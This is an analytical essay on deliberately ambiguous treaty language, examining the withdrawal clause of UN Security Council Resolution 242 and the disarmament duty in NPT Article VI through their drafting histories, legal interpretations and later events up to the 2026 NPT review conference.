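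In the last days of negotiations, Caradon pointed the Americans and Israelis to the indefinite wording of the withdrawal clause, and the Arab, Soviet and nonaligned delegations to the preamble. He also told Arab diplomats that the clause covered all the territories.

The gap must have been obvious to every delegation by the time of the vote. The UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967) records Syria's delegate reading out a news bulletin that said Israelis "could live" with a draft that did not name the prewar lines. India's delegate said he understood the draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories", though he did not rule out mutual adjustments. Caradon welcomed India's decision not to press its own draft, and added that each delegation spoke only for itself and "it is only the resolution that will bind us". All fifteen members then voted in favor. Afterward Eban told India's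 delegate that every omission from the text was deliberate, and the Soviet delegate then endorsed India's interpretation. Goldberg said he had voted for the resolution, not for any of the speeches except his own. Eban, who spoke last, said he would send his government only the English version.

This meets the conditions for constructive ambiguity about as well as any case can. The drafters knew they disagreed about the extent of withdrawal and deliberately left it out, and Washington and Moscow would each have opposed a text that settled it against its position. However, the governments that had fought the war had no vote. Syria rejected the resolution, and Israel, Egypt and Jordan had promised little more than to receive the envoy.

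### Two readings of the withdrawal clause

Arab governments, McHugo and Lynk hold that Israel must leave all the land it captured in 1967 as part of a peace, and may keep some of it only if the other side freely agrees (the full-withdrawal reading). Israeli governments hold that the Council fixed no line, so Israel has to withdraw only to secure boundaries the parties have yet to negotiate, and may stay where it is until then (the negotiated-line reading). Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official in 1967, defended the negotiated-line reading for decades. Meir Rosenne, a former Israeli ambassador in Washington, also defended it in *Understanding UN Security Council Resolution 242*.

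The readings are closer than they appear, since McHugo accepts that the parties may swap land and Rosenne accepts that Israel must negotiate. They differ over what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the resolution requires full withdrawal, the line of June 4, 1967 is the default, and Israel needs Arab consent for any departure from it. If the resolution fixes no line, there is no default, and an Arab state needs Israeli consent to get anything back, while Israel can wait longer for an agreement because its army already holds the land.

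Some writers go further and read the missing "all" as giving Israel a right to keep part of the territory. The resolution gives little support for this reading. No clause lets Israel choose what to keep, and no Council member claimed otherwise in the final debate. The legal scholar Sharon Korman, whom McHugo criticizes for conceding too much, thinks the Council would have approved border changes for security, but only in a freely negotiated settlement.

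McHugo compares the withdrawal clause to a park notice telling owners to keep dogs on a lead near ponds, which nobody would take to mean only some dogs or some ponds. He adds that the Council also left out "all" when it called for free navigation "through international waterways in the area", and surely did not mean only some of them.

These examples show that leaving out "all" does not limit a phrase to "some", but they do not show that the phrase means "all". In English, a plural without an article usually covers the whole class when it appears in a rule, but it need not when it describes an event. For example, an army that "withdrew from villages captured in the spring" may have kept a few. The withdrawal clause is a rule about one event, so it can be read either way and is ambiguous in the strict sense.

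Rosenne relies more on "secure and recognized boundaries". He argues that the old armistice lines had been neither secure nor recognized, so the Council must have expected new ones, and that the phrase would be pointless if Israel simply had to return to the old lines. The Egyptian jurist Nabil Elaraby answered that the prewar lines lacked recognition and peace, and that both could come without moving them. The phrase also applies to every state in the area, so it protects Jordan's boundaries as much as Israel's. The Argentine delegate took it to mean security within *agreed* boundaries. The words probably support no more than that, since they allow new lines but don't require them.

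If no state may acquire territory by war, as the preamble states, it is hard to see how Israel could keep any of the land without the other side's consent. Rosenne replies that preambles create no obligations, citing an international ruling on League of Nations resolutions, and that the drafters put the principle in the preamble to avoid creating one. He also argues that the principle applies to aggressors, not to a state that takes land in self-defense.

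The point about preambles has some merit. Michael Wood, a British authority on interpreting Council resolutions, warned that delegations use them as a "dumping ground" for proposals they cannot get into the operative paragraphs. But even if a preamble imposes no duty by itself, an interpreter may use it to choose between two meanings of an operative clause, as several delegates did on the day of the vote. The self-defense argument is weaker. In 1970 the General Assembly declared by consensus that no territorial acquisition resulting from force is lawful, with no exception for the victim of an attack, and most international lawyers agree. Some Israeli and American lawyers add that Jordan's title to the West Bank was defective. This may be true, but it would not give Israel the title, and it is irrelevant to Sinai and the Golan.

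The drafting record strongly supports the negotiated-line reading, because three of the five drafts explicitly required full withdrawal and the Council adopted one that did not. McHugo replies that the International Court of Justice has declined to assume that negotiators who drop a phrase adopt its opposite. He also notes that Eban opposed both of Caradon's additions and lost, and that nobody proposed the word "some".

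The speeches at the vote support reading the resolution as requiring full withdrawal, although proponents of this reading overcount the delegates who endorsed it. McHugo counts ten of the fifteen Council members in favor, and Lynk says eight stated explicitly that Israel had to return everything. In the record of November 22, only five delegates say so explicitly, those of India, Mali, Nigeria, Bulgaria and the Soviet Union. The French and Ethiopian delegates came close. Brazil's delegate rejected conquest in general but allowed for agreed changes to borders. Argentina's said he would have preferred a clearer text with "all the territories", which suggests he did not think the text already meant that. Still, the members that stayed silent on the point, including the United States, did not contradict the others. Rosenne quotes the Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, as admitting after the vote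 that Israel could withdraw as far as it found convenient, but in that day's record Kuznetsov insists on full withdrawal. The remark seems to come from a debate two weeks earlier, when he was attacking the American draft.

American papers support the same conclusion. According to the State Department, Johnson and his advisers hoped after the war that Israel would exchange the captured territory, "with minor exceptions", for recognition and secure boundaries. Goldberg's promise to Hussein was consistent with that hope. So the United States, which did more than any other government to keep "the" out of the resolution, privately expected Israel to give back nearly all the territory.

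**The French version.** France's delegate told the Council that the French text, "equally authentic with the English", left no room for ambiguity. Lapidoth, in *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five* (1992), replies that tribunals often prefer the language in which the negotiators worked, and here the British draft was in English. She also cites Rostow's account that the British and American governments complained as soon as the French text appeared, and that UN officials and the French government told them French offered no other way to put it. Rosenne, who is on the same side of the argument as Lapidoth, does offer an alternative, "de territoires". If the two versions have to be reconciled, full withdrawal is the easier reading to defend, because the English can be read to mean what the French says more easily than the French can be read to mean "some". But it would be strange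 to let a translation settle a point that the Council's members had fought over in English and left open.

Both sides also cite Caradon in their support. Rosenne reports that he repeatedly denied any intention to demand a return to the 1967 lines, and in 1974 Caradon did tell a Beirut newspaper that such a demand would have been wrong because the old positions were artificial, just where the soldiers had stopped in 1948. Yet in 1981 he wrote, in a passage Lynk quotes, that there could be "no justification for annexation" of land beyond the 1967 line merely because Israel had conquered it. The statements are consistent because the changes he had in mind were to straighten the line at awkward places such as Latrun and Tulkarm, to the benefit of both sides.

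The statements of George Brown, Caradon's former superior, are harder to reconcile. As foreign secretary, Brown told the General Assembly in June 1967 that war should not lead to territorial aggrandizement. In January 1970, out of office, he told the *Jerusalem Post* that the missing "the" meant Israel would not withdraw from all the territories. McHugo warns against relying on such recollections because the speakers often had a policy or a reputation to defend, and the warning applies to Caradon's recollections too.

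The evidence favors reading the resolution as requiring full withdrawal, with small changes by agreement. This is roughly what India said publicly, what Washington promised Jordan and what Caradon later described. But nobody had the authority to impose this reading on Israel, and Israel could cite the wording as a respectable reason to reject it.

### From Jarring to the 1973 war

Leaving the extent of withdrawal open secured a unanimous vote and allowed a peace envoy to be appointed. On November 23 the Secretary-General, U Thant, chose Gunnar Jarring, the Swedish ambassador in Moscow. The US State Department's *Volume Summary* for the following years records that his mission "stumbled immediately over varying interpretations" of the resolution. The Arab governments regarded it as a set of duties to carry out, beginning with withdrawal, while Israel regarded it as a list of subjects for direct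 negotiation. When Jarring sent the governments written questions in March 1969, they mostly repeated what they had already told him.

Resolution 242 also didn't specify the order of steps, which caused as much trouble as the unstated extent of withdrawal. Egypt wanted Israel to commit to a withdrawal timetable before peace talks began. Even Egypt's Soviet ally hesitated over this. JTA's *Kosygin Demands Israel Withdraw from Territories Stops Short of Demanding Time Table* reports that Kosygin called for withdrawal in a speech to Egyptian visitors but did not demand a timetable.

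On February 8, 1971, Jarring tried exact wording for the Egyptian front. He asked Egypt to commit to a peace agreement with Israel, and Israel to commit to withdrawing from Egyptian territory to the old international boundary between Egypt and Palestine. He wanted both commitments at the same time so that neither side had to go first.

Egypt answered within a week that it was ready to enter into a peace agreement. It was the first Arab government to tell the UN this officially. It attached conditions, including withdrawal from the Gaza Strip and a settlement for the refugees. Israel welcomed Egypt's readiness for peace and offered to withdraw to "secure, recognized and agreed boundaries", but added that it "will not withdraw to the pre-June 5, 1967 lines". Historians still argue over whether this was a lost chance for peace. Jarring had asked the question that the Council had avoided, and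 his mission never recovered from the incompatible answers.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, to recover the land by force. On October 22 the Council adopted Resolution 338, calling for a ceasefire and for the parties to start implementing Resolution 242 "in all of its parts" immediately afterward. It also decided that negotiations between them should begin at the same time. Arab governments could cite the demand for implementation, and Israel the demand for negotiations.

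Resolution 338, adopted in 1973, strengthened the legal standing of Resolution 242 but did not clarify how far Israel had to withdraw. The Security Council had adopted Resolution 242 under the chapter of the UN Charter on peaceful settlement, and many lawyers considered it a recommendation. McHugo argues that the wording of Resolution 338 made Resolution 242 binding. Syria also accepted Resolution 242 by accepting Resolution 338.

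The United States then helped keep it that way. In a memorandum accompanying an Egyptian–Israeli agreement of September 1975 (Rosenne dates it to December 1973), it promised Israel that it would vote against any attempt in the Council to change either resolution in ways incompatible with its original purpose. The Council was the obvious body to explain its own words, but a permanent member had now promised to block any explanation that Israel would regard as a change.

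### Sinai and the territories Israel kept

Egypt regained Sinai through a treaty that specified how far Israel would withdraw, which Resolution 242 had left open. In the peace treaty of March 26, 1979, which refers to the resolution, Israel agreed to withdraw its forces and civilians "behind the international boundary between Egypt and mandated Palestine", the boundary Jarring had named eight years earlier. Annexes set out the stages of the withdrawal, with maps, troop limits for each zone and arrangements for outside monitors. Israel dismantled its settlements in Sinai and finished withdrawing on April 25, 1982, except at one spot.

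The spot was Taba, a strip of beach on the Gulf of Aqaba where an Israeli company had built a hotel. Both governments accepted the international boundary but disagreed about where some of its old marker pillars had stood. The treaty required them to negotiate such disputes and, if that failed, go to conciliation or arbitration. Egypt wanted arbitration but Israel resisted, and they agreed to it only in 1986. They asked a five-member tribunal to locate fourteen pillars. In September 1988 the tribunal voted four to one to place the pillar at Taba where Egypt had said it was. The dissenter was Ruth Lapidoth, Israel's appointee, who wrote the 1992 article on Resolution 242. Israel handed over the beach in March 1989.

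The Taba dispute also concerned the extent of a withdrawal, but it involved only a few hundred meters, and the governments had agreed on who would make the final ruling. Nobody had to decide what "withdrawal" meant. Resolution 242 left the status of a much larger area open and named no one to rule on it.

Lynk cites Sinai as evidence that the resolution requires full withdrawal, since Israel implemented it there by returning to the prewar line. Rosenne replies that Egypt tried to make its treaty the model for the other fronts and got only the qualification "as appropriate". Rosenne is persuasive on this narrow point, because a state that returns all the territory in one bargain does not admit that it was obliged to. Sinai also had an old international border and enough empty desert to keep the armies apart, and Israel was far less attached to it than to Jerusalem or the West Bank.

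Elsewhere, Israel settled land and extended its law while the resolution's meaning remained in dispute. It had extended its law to East Jerusalem in June 1967, before the vote, and on the day the Council adopted the resolution, Syria's delegate read out press reports of a new kibbutz on the Golan and another on the Sinai coast. The Israeli parliament declared united Jerusalem the country's capital in 1980 and extended Israeli law to the Golan in 1981. The Council declared both measures void. Roughly 700,000 Israelis now live in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, so a full withdrawal would be far harder for any Israeli government than it would have been in 1967.

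Israel's negotiating partner also changed. Jordan, to which Goldberg had promised the West Bank, gave up its claim in 1988. Later that year the Palestine Liberation Organization accepted Resolution 242, which does not mention the Palestinians by name. In the Oslo Accords of the 1990s, Israel and the PLO agreed that their final settlement would implement the resolution, but not on what it required. When their negotiators discussed maps, they usually measured offers as percentages of the West Bank, starting from the 1967 line. This made full withdrawal the baseline for the calculations, though no Israeli government accepted it as an obligation.

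Lynk argues that the ambiguity let Israel claim compliance while it settled the land, but he calls the ambiguity a "shallow" explanation for the resolution's failure. The Council later passed clear resolutions on Jerusalem, the Golan and the settlements, and Israel defied them with few consequences. So a resolution requiring withdrawal from "all" the territories might well have failed too, if the Council had managed to pass one. The ambiguous wording probably made the early years of delay easier to defend, especially in Washington, but clearer wording would not have supplied the missing enforcement.

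### Later rulings on the 1967 line

The Council came closest to interpreting Resolution 242 in Resolution 2334, adopted on December 23, 2016. Fourteen members voted in favor and the United States abstained. The Council declared that it "will not recognize any changes to the 4 June 1967 lines" except those that the parties agree on through negotiations. It also declared that the settlements have no legal validity. The resolution makes the 1967 line the default, which is the point on which the two readings differ. The permanent members still did not all agree. In 2019 the United States recognized the Golan as part of Israel, although Syria had not agreed to the change.

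The International Court of Justice reached a similar result for the Palestinian territories on different grounds. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank, the Court cited the preamble of Resolution 242 and held that all the territory beyond the old armistice line, including East Jerusalem, remained occupied. Its advisory opinion of July 19, 2024 went much further, finding by eleven votes to four that Israel's continued presence in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza was unlawful and that Israel must end it as rapidly as possible.

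The Court reasoned that Israel had annexed parts of the land and denied the Palestinians self-determination, and that security concerns could not override the ban on acquiring territory by force. It did not rely on an interpretation of the phrase "from territories". Its conclusion leaves little legal basis for the negotiated-line reading in these territories, since a state whose presence is already unlawful can hardly be entitled to stay until it obtains a border it likes.

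The opinion also affects the order of steps. In 1967 the Council listed withdrawal and an end to belligerency together as parts of one peace. Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu objected in a joint opinion that the majority had neglected this framework, in which Israel's withdrawal and its security depend on each other. Their objection has a basis in the text. Mali was unusual among the Council members that voted for Resolution 242 in insisting that withdrawal be unconditional. The Court's conclusion is closer to Mali's position than to Caradon's "balanced whole".

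Advisory opinions do not bind states, and Israel rejected this one. In September 2024 the General Assembly demanded that Israel end its presence within twelve months, but Israel did not withdraw by the deadline. In July 2025 the Israeli parliament voted 71 to 13 for a non-binding motion in favor of applying Israeli sovereignty to the West Bank. Two months later the General Assembly voted 142 to 10 to endorse a declaration calling for two states with secure and recognized borders on the basis of the 1967 lines. The Security Council's Resolution 2803 of November 2025, on Gaza, did not address the final border.

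## NPT Article VI: a duty to negotiate without a deadline

The side that holds what is in dispute can usually wait, as Israel could with the territory it captured in 1967. In the NPT, the dispute is over nuclear weapons. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, because each had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises never to have one. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV and a promise of disarmament negotiations under Article VI.

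### The words of the article

The NPT's duties to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons are firm. In Article I the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. In Article II the other members promise not to receive such weapons and not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and in Article III they accept international inspections. The wording of Article II leaves a state that secretly builds a bomb little room to claim a different interpretation.

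In Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on three subjects: "effective measures relating to cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date", effective measures relating to nuclear disarmament, and "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control".

A state can "pursue negotiations" without reaching an agreement, and perhaps without starting talks if no other state will join them. But "good faith" sets a minimum. In a 1969 case on North Sea seabed boundaries, the International Court of Justice held that states with a duty to negotiate must make the talks meaningful, which they fail to do if they insist on their own position without considering any change. By that test, a state that refuses all talks breaks Article VI even on a lenient reading. A state that talks for years and concedes nothing may also break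 it, but this is hard to prove.

The general phrase "effective measures" covers any step that would help end the arms race or reduce the arsenals. The delegates had a fair idea of which steps they meant. In August 1968, six weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the disarmament committee in Geneva adopted an agenda that repeated the article's words as a heading and listed under it a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, and the reduction and eventual elimination of stockpiles. But the article does not oblige anyone to accept any of them.

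"At an early date" is vague, and it applies only to ending the arms race. The article sets no time limit for nuclear disarmament. A nuclear-weapon state could argue that the race ended with the Cold War, and that the article's only reference to time therefore no longer applies. That argument is harder to make now that China is expanding its arsenal and the United States and Russia are replacing theirs.

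*General and complete disarmament* means all states give up their armed forces, except what they need to keep order at home. The United States and the Soviet Union endorsed the idea in 1961, but no government has seriously negotiated on it for decades. Article VI lists it separately from nuclear disarmament, but the preamble refers to eliminating nuclear arsenals "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore argue that it may keep its last weapons until every army has disbanded.

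### How the drafters arrived at them

Ireland proposed the treaty's basic exchange in a 1961 UN resolution: states with nuclear weapons would not hand them over, and states without them would not acquire any. The exchange did not cover disarmament. The superpowers could not start serious work until late 1966, when they settled what the treaty would mean for NATO. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, and George Bunn, an American lawyer, worked on the wording of Articles I and II that fall. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The preamble declared an intention to end the arms race, but no article dealt with disarmament.

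Several of the committee's eight non-aligned members, including India and Sweden, had proposed a package that would make the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons depend on specific steps by the nuclear powers, such as a test ban and an end to producing material for bombs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that this would make a treaty impossible. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) recounts that most of the others accepted this. Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, told the committee that insisting on specific measures would amount to opposing the treaty itself.

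In September 1967 Castañeda proposed a duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith" toward a list of named measures, and called it an "imperfect obligation". The superpowers' revised draft of January 1968 kept the duty to pursue negotiations but dropped the list. Sweden conceded that a legal duty "to arrive at agreements" was hardly workable and asked for smaller changes. The final text of March 1968 included two of them, adding "at an early date" and inserting "nuclear" before "disarmament". India insisted on specific measures and never joined the treaty.

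The states without nuclear weapons also won two procedures for applying pressure later. First, under Article VIII the parties could meet every five years to review how the treaty was working. British officials told West Germany that this would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Second, the treaty would last only 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. Western allies wanted this limit too, and Italy's ambassador called a permanent treaty an "iron corset".

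The wording of Article VI was deliberate, the disagreement was public, and neither camp would have signed the other's preferred text, so Article VI meets the conditions for constructive ambiguity. Resolution 242 allowed each side in 1967 to claim that the text supported its view on withdrawal. By contrast, the non-aligned states knew in 1968 that they had lost on specific measures, and they accepted an open promise with regular opportunities to complain about it. The strongest reading of Article VI is a duty to complete the negotiations, which Sweden had already given up as unworkable.

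### A duty to try or a duty to succeed

Most of the legal argument is about whether Article VI contains an obligation of conduct or of result. Christopher Ford, then a US official responsible for nonproliferation, made a detailed case for an obligation of conduct in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). He first contrasts Article VI with Articles I to III, which state plain duties. If the drafters had meant that states must conclude disarmament agreements, he argues, they could have written that. He reads "pursue" as an admission that a state may honestly try and fail, perhaps because others do not cooperate.

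The drafting history supports Ford, since the committee considered and rejected a link to specific measures. The American negotiator Gerard Smith said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement" because nobody could predict how negotiations would turn out. Ford also points out that the duty falls on "each of the Parties". If the United States is in breach because the world has not disarmed, so are most other members, which have done little about general and complete disarmament.

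In July 1996 the International Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion in an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges were sharply divided on that question but unanimous on Article VI, including those from all five nuclear-weapon states. They found that states must both negotiate on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks "to a conclusion", and described this as a duty to achieve "a precise result".

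The Court gave few reasons for this, but there are good ones. The other members gave up nuclear weapons at once, under inspection, and since 1995 their commitment has been permanent. If the nuclear powers could satisfy Article VI by talking indefinitely, the exchange would be very one-sided, and an interpreter should read a treaty in light of its purpose. Good faith also requires aiming at an agreement, because a government that never intends to agree is not really negotiating.

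Ford objects that nobody had asked the Court about Article VI, so its remarks were an aside and possibly beyond its powers. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, voted for the finding but also called it a dictum, a comment on a matter not before the Court. The finding has less authority because it is a dictum in an advisory opinion, but it was unanimous and came from the UN's main court, so it is still the most authoritative reading of Article VI.

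Ford has the stronger argument on the narrow question. No state can conclude a treaty alone, so it would be odd to hold one in breach just because no treaty exists. The Court's formula makes more sense as a requirement that states negotiate with the aim of concluding a treaty and continue until they do. On that view, a nuclear-weapon state would be in breach if it turned down a workable and verifiable deal, but not if other states rejected its honest offers. The two readings are then fairly close, and neither sets a deadline.

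Some of Ford's other arguments are weaker. The preamble speaks of easing international tension "in order to facilitate" disarmament, and he infers that tensions have to ease first. But easing tension can make disarmament easier without being a precondition for it. Governments have long disagreed about this. Nuclear-weapon states often argue that they can disarm only when the world is safer, and many other members reply that Article VI contains no such condition.

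### Whether review conferences can settle the meaning

Review conferences have adopted several documents on Article VI by consensus. If these count as later agreements between the parties on the treaty's meaning, an interpreter must take them into account, and they fill in much of what the drafters left open.

The best candidate is the final document of 2000, in which the parties agreed on 13 "practical steps" for carrying out Article VI. They included bringing the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty into force, concluding within five years a treaty against producing material for bombs, and preserving the 1972 US–Soviet treaty limiting missile defenses. The nuclear-weapon states also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely, and the document described nuclear disarmament as something to which all parties "are committed under Article VI".

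Ford accepts that a review conference could adopt an agreed interpretation of the treaty but denies that the one in 2000 did so. On his view, the 2000 document was a political program, which a government could abandon without breaking the treaty. The United States acted accordingly when it withdrew from the missile defense treaty in 2002, and by the 2005 review conference the George W. Bush administration no longer considered itself bound by the 13 steps.

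The UN's International Law Commission, a group of experts that codifies international law, took a middle position in 2018. A decision by a conference of treaty members can count as a later agreement on what the treaty means if it expresses "agreement in substance", even if the members adopted it by consensus. Consensus alone is not enough, since a state may let a text pass without accepting its legal interpretation. By this standard most of the 13 steps look like policy. One step, for example, calls for preserving a particular agreement on missile defenses, which a treaty that does not mention such defenses can hardly require. The sentence linking total elimination to Article VI looks more like interpretation. It makes it hard for a nuclear-weapon state to argue that elimination is optional or must wait for general and complete disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

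Delegations at the 2026 conference still treated the question as open. Elbahtimy noted in *One Day To Go* that the third revision of the draft outcome replaced a declaration of principles with a list of things that the parties "decide", and that it cited the article on review conferences. These changes would have given the text a stronger procedural basis if the conference had adopted it.

### What the wording secured, and what followed

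The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, more than almost any other arms control agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. States joined mostly because they wanted their neighbors to stay non-nuclear, and some because a nuclear-armed ally promised to protect them. Article VI was not the main reason, but Harries, like many others, thinks negotiators could hardly have won enough signatures without it, because governments needed to be able to tell their citizens that the inequality was temporary. The article's vagueness also made membership easy for the nuclear powers. France and China both joined in 1992, long after building their arsenals.

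The 25 years ran out in 1995, and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. To secure the extension, the nuclear-weapon states agreed to principles that included completing the test ban by 1996 and making "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The parties also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Harries describes the original time limit as a "pressure valve" that the extension closed. The extension made every country safer from neighbors acquiring nuclear weapons. But the states without nuclear weapons gave up the one date on which they could have refused to continue unless disarmament went faster, in exchange for more promises that were similarly open-ended.

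| Conference | Result | Main content, or main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Treaty extended indefinitely | Principles on disarmament, Middle East resolution |
| 2000 | Final document | The 13 steps |
| 2005 | No agreement | Disputes over the agenda and earlier promises |
| 2010 | Final document | Plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament |
| 2015 | No agreement | Proposed conference on a Middle East zone |
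| 2022 | No agreement | Russian occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No agreement | Iran's nuclear program and the attacks on it |

The promises of 2000 and 2010 led to little. The test ban treaty is still not in force, and talks on material for bombs never began. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, with the largest reductions coming from bilateral deals at the end of the Cold War. These cuts owe more to the collapse of the Soviet Union than to Article VI, though American officials cite them as evidence of compliance.

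**The Marshall Islands cases.** The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, seeking a binding ruling that they had failed to negotiate on disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and of these only Britain belongs to the NPT.

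The Court never ruled on Article VI. In October 2016 it held that it had no jurisdiction because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims. The Court said a dispute exists only if the state being sued was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the other side opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had criticized the nuclear powers at international meetings, but too generally for Britain to know that its own conduct was at issue. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. A claimant could have avoided this problem by writing to the British government before filing. In February 2017, however, Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, excluding disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agree to let the Court hear them. Britain was the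 only one of the five that could have faced a ruling, so Article VI now has no authoritative interpreter.

Other governments gave up on persuading the nuclear powers and wrote their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021. Supporters regard it as one of the "effective measures" that Article VI requires. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the nuclear-weapon states say it undermines the NPT. Two years before the vote, Harries warned that frustration over disarmament could build political momentum that the NPT could not contain. That frustration was strong enough to produce the ban treaty, but it changed little, because the treaty's members all remained in the NPT.

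### The 2026 conference and the end of New START

For decades the nuclear powers' best evidence of compliance was a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow. The last was New START, signed in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

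The United States objected that New START covered neither short-range weapons, of which Russia has many more, nor any Chinese weapons, and it wants talks that include China. The day after the treaty expired, China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would "not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage", arguing that the two largest nuclear powers have to make cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026).

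Each government can find some support in Article VI. The duty falls on "each of the Parties", which includes China. But the article sets no order of steps, so China can argue in good faith that a state with a tenth of the weapons need not go first. A flat refusal to negotiate is still hard to reconcile even with Ford's reading, under which the article requires parties only to pursue negotiations.

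The eleventh review conference opened in New York in April 2026, with no US–Russian nuclear limits in force and soon after American and Israeli attacks on Iran. An early draft of the outcome noted "the lack of progress on good faith negotiations" and asked the nuclear-weapon states to act "urgently" or "at an early date" on several points. France and Russia objected that this language would "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context". *Into the Final Week*, a commentary from the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, argues that a literal reading of the treaty does not allow such excuses.

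*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, cooperated to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists points that disappeared or became weaker, including the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. In the final version, the conference would have called only for "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions". That is weaker than Article VI, in which the parties promised negotiations.

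By then the disarmament section had become vague enough for the United States to say it was prepared to accept the whole document. The remaining dispute was over one of the clearest sentences in the draft, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran refused to accept it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. On May 22 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

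Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. None failed because of Article VI. This is evidence against blaming the article's open wording for the treaty's recent troubles, though it may partly reflect how little about disarmament the nuclear powers now allow in a draft. Earlier conferences did break down over Article VI, as in 1990, when the parties could not agree on a test ban.

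Governments still accused one another of violating the article. Iran called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to give up their arsenals a "manifest violation" of their obligations. An American official said that all five nuclear-weapon states had responsibilities under Article VI, so Washington had proposed talks among them. China called the proposal an attempt to shift the burden. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying, since they are not negotiating limits or reductions with one another. He adds that the American and Russian arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

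Little had changed by the end of the year. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On November 19 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared they would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

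### Nuclear sharing and the firmer articles

Articles I and II are clearer than Article VI, but the legal scholar Hood argued in 2025 that they are also ambiguous on nuclear sharing.

The United States keeps nuclear bombs at bases in several NATO countries that have promised not to have any. American troops guard the bombs in peacetime. In a war, if the American president approved, allied pilots could drop them from allied aircraft. Article I forbids the United States to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them "directly or indirectly", and Article II forbids the allies to receive either.

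The American position is that no transfer takes place unless there is a decision to go to war, and that the treaty would then no longer apply. American officials explained this to the Soviet Union in 1967 and published it in 1968, and Moscow did not object at the time. The superpowers had just agreed to rule out a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet while leaving the existing arrangements alone, and they needed wording that did both. Critics reply that the treaty has no exception for war, and that training allied pilots to drop the bombs already gives their governments a share of control. Russia took up this criticism in later decades, but in 2023 it cited NATO's example when it announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

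"Transfer" and "control" therefore have two readings, and the states with an interest in nuclear sharing rely on the lenient one. The issue came up again in 2026, when several Western European governments defended the practice as consistent with the letter of the treaty. The final draft dropped a paragraph that only noted "ongoing discussion" of the subject.

Hood's point is a useful corrective, but Article II is still less open to interpretation than Article VI. The disputed cases under Article II are few and visible, and custody of the weapons remains with a state that already had them. Nobody reads the article as allowing Germany to build its own bomb. The parties do dispute what Article VI's central duty requires.

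### Slow erosion or deadlock

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only state that has joined the NPT as a non-nuclear member and then built nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and Syria violated their obligations but never built a weapon. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, and three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons they had inherited. Alliances, cost and American pressure explain part of this record, but Timerbaev, who had helped to draft the treaty, had good grounds for later judging that it had largely achieved its goals.

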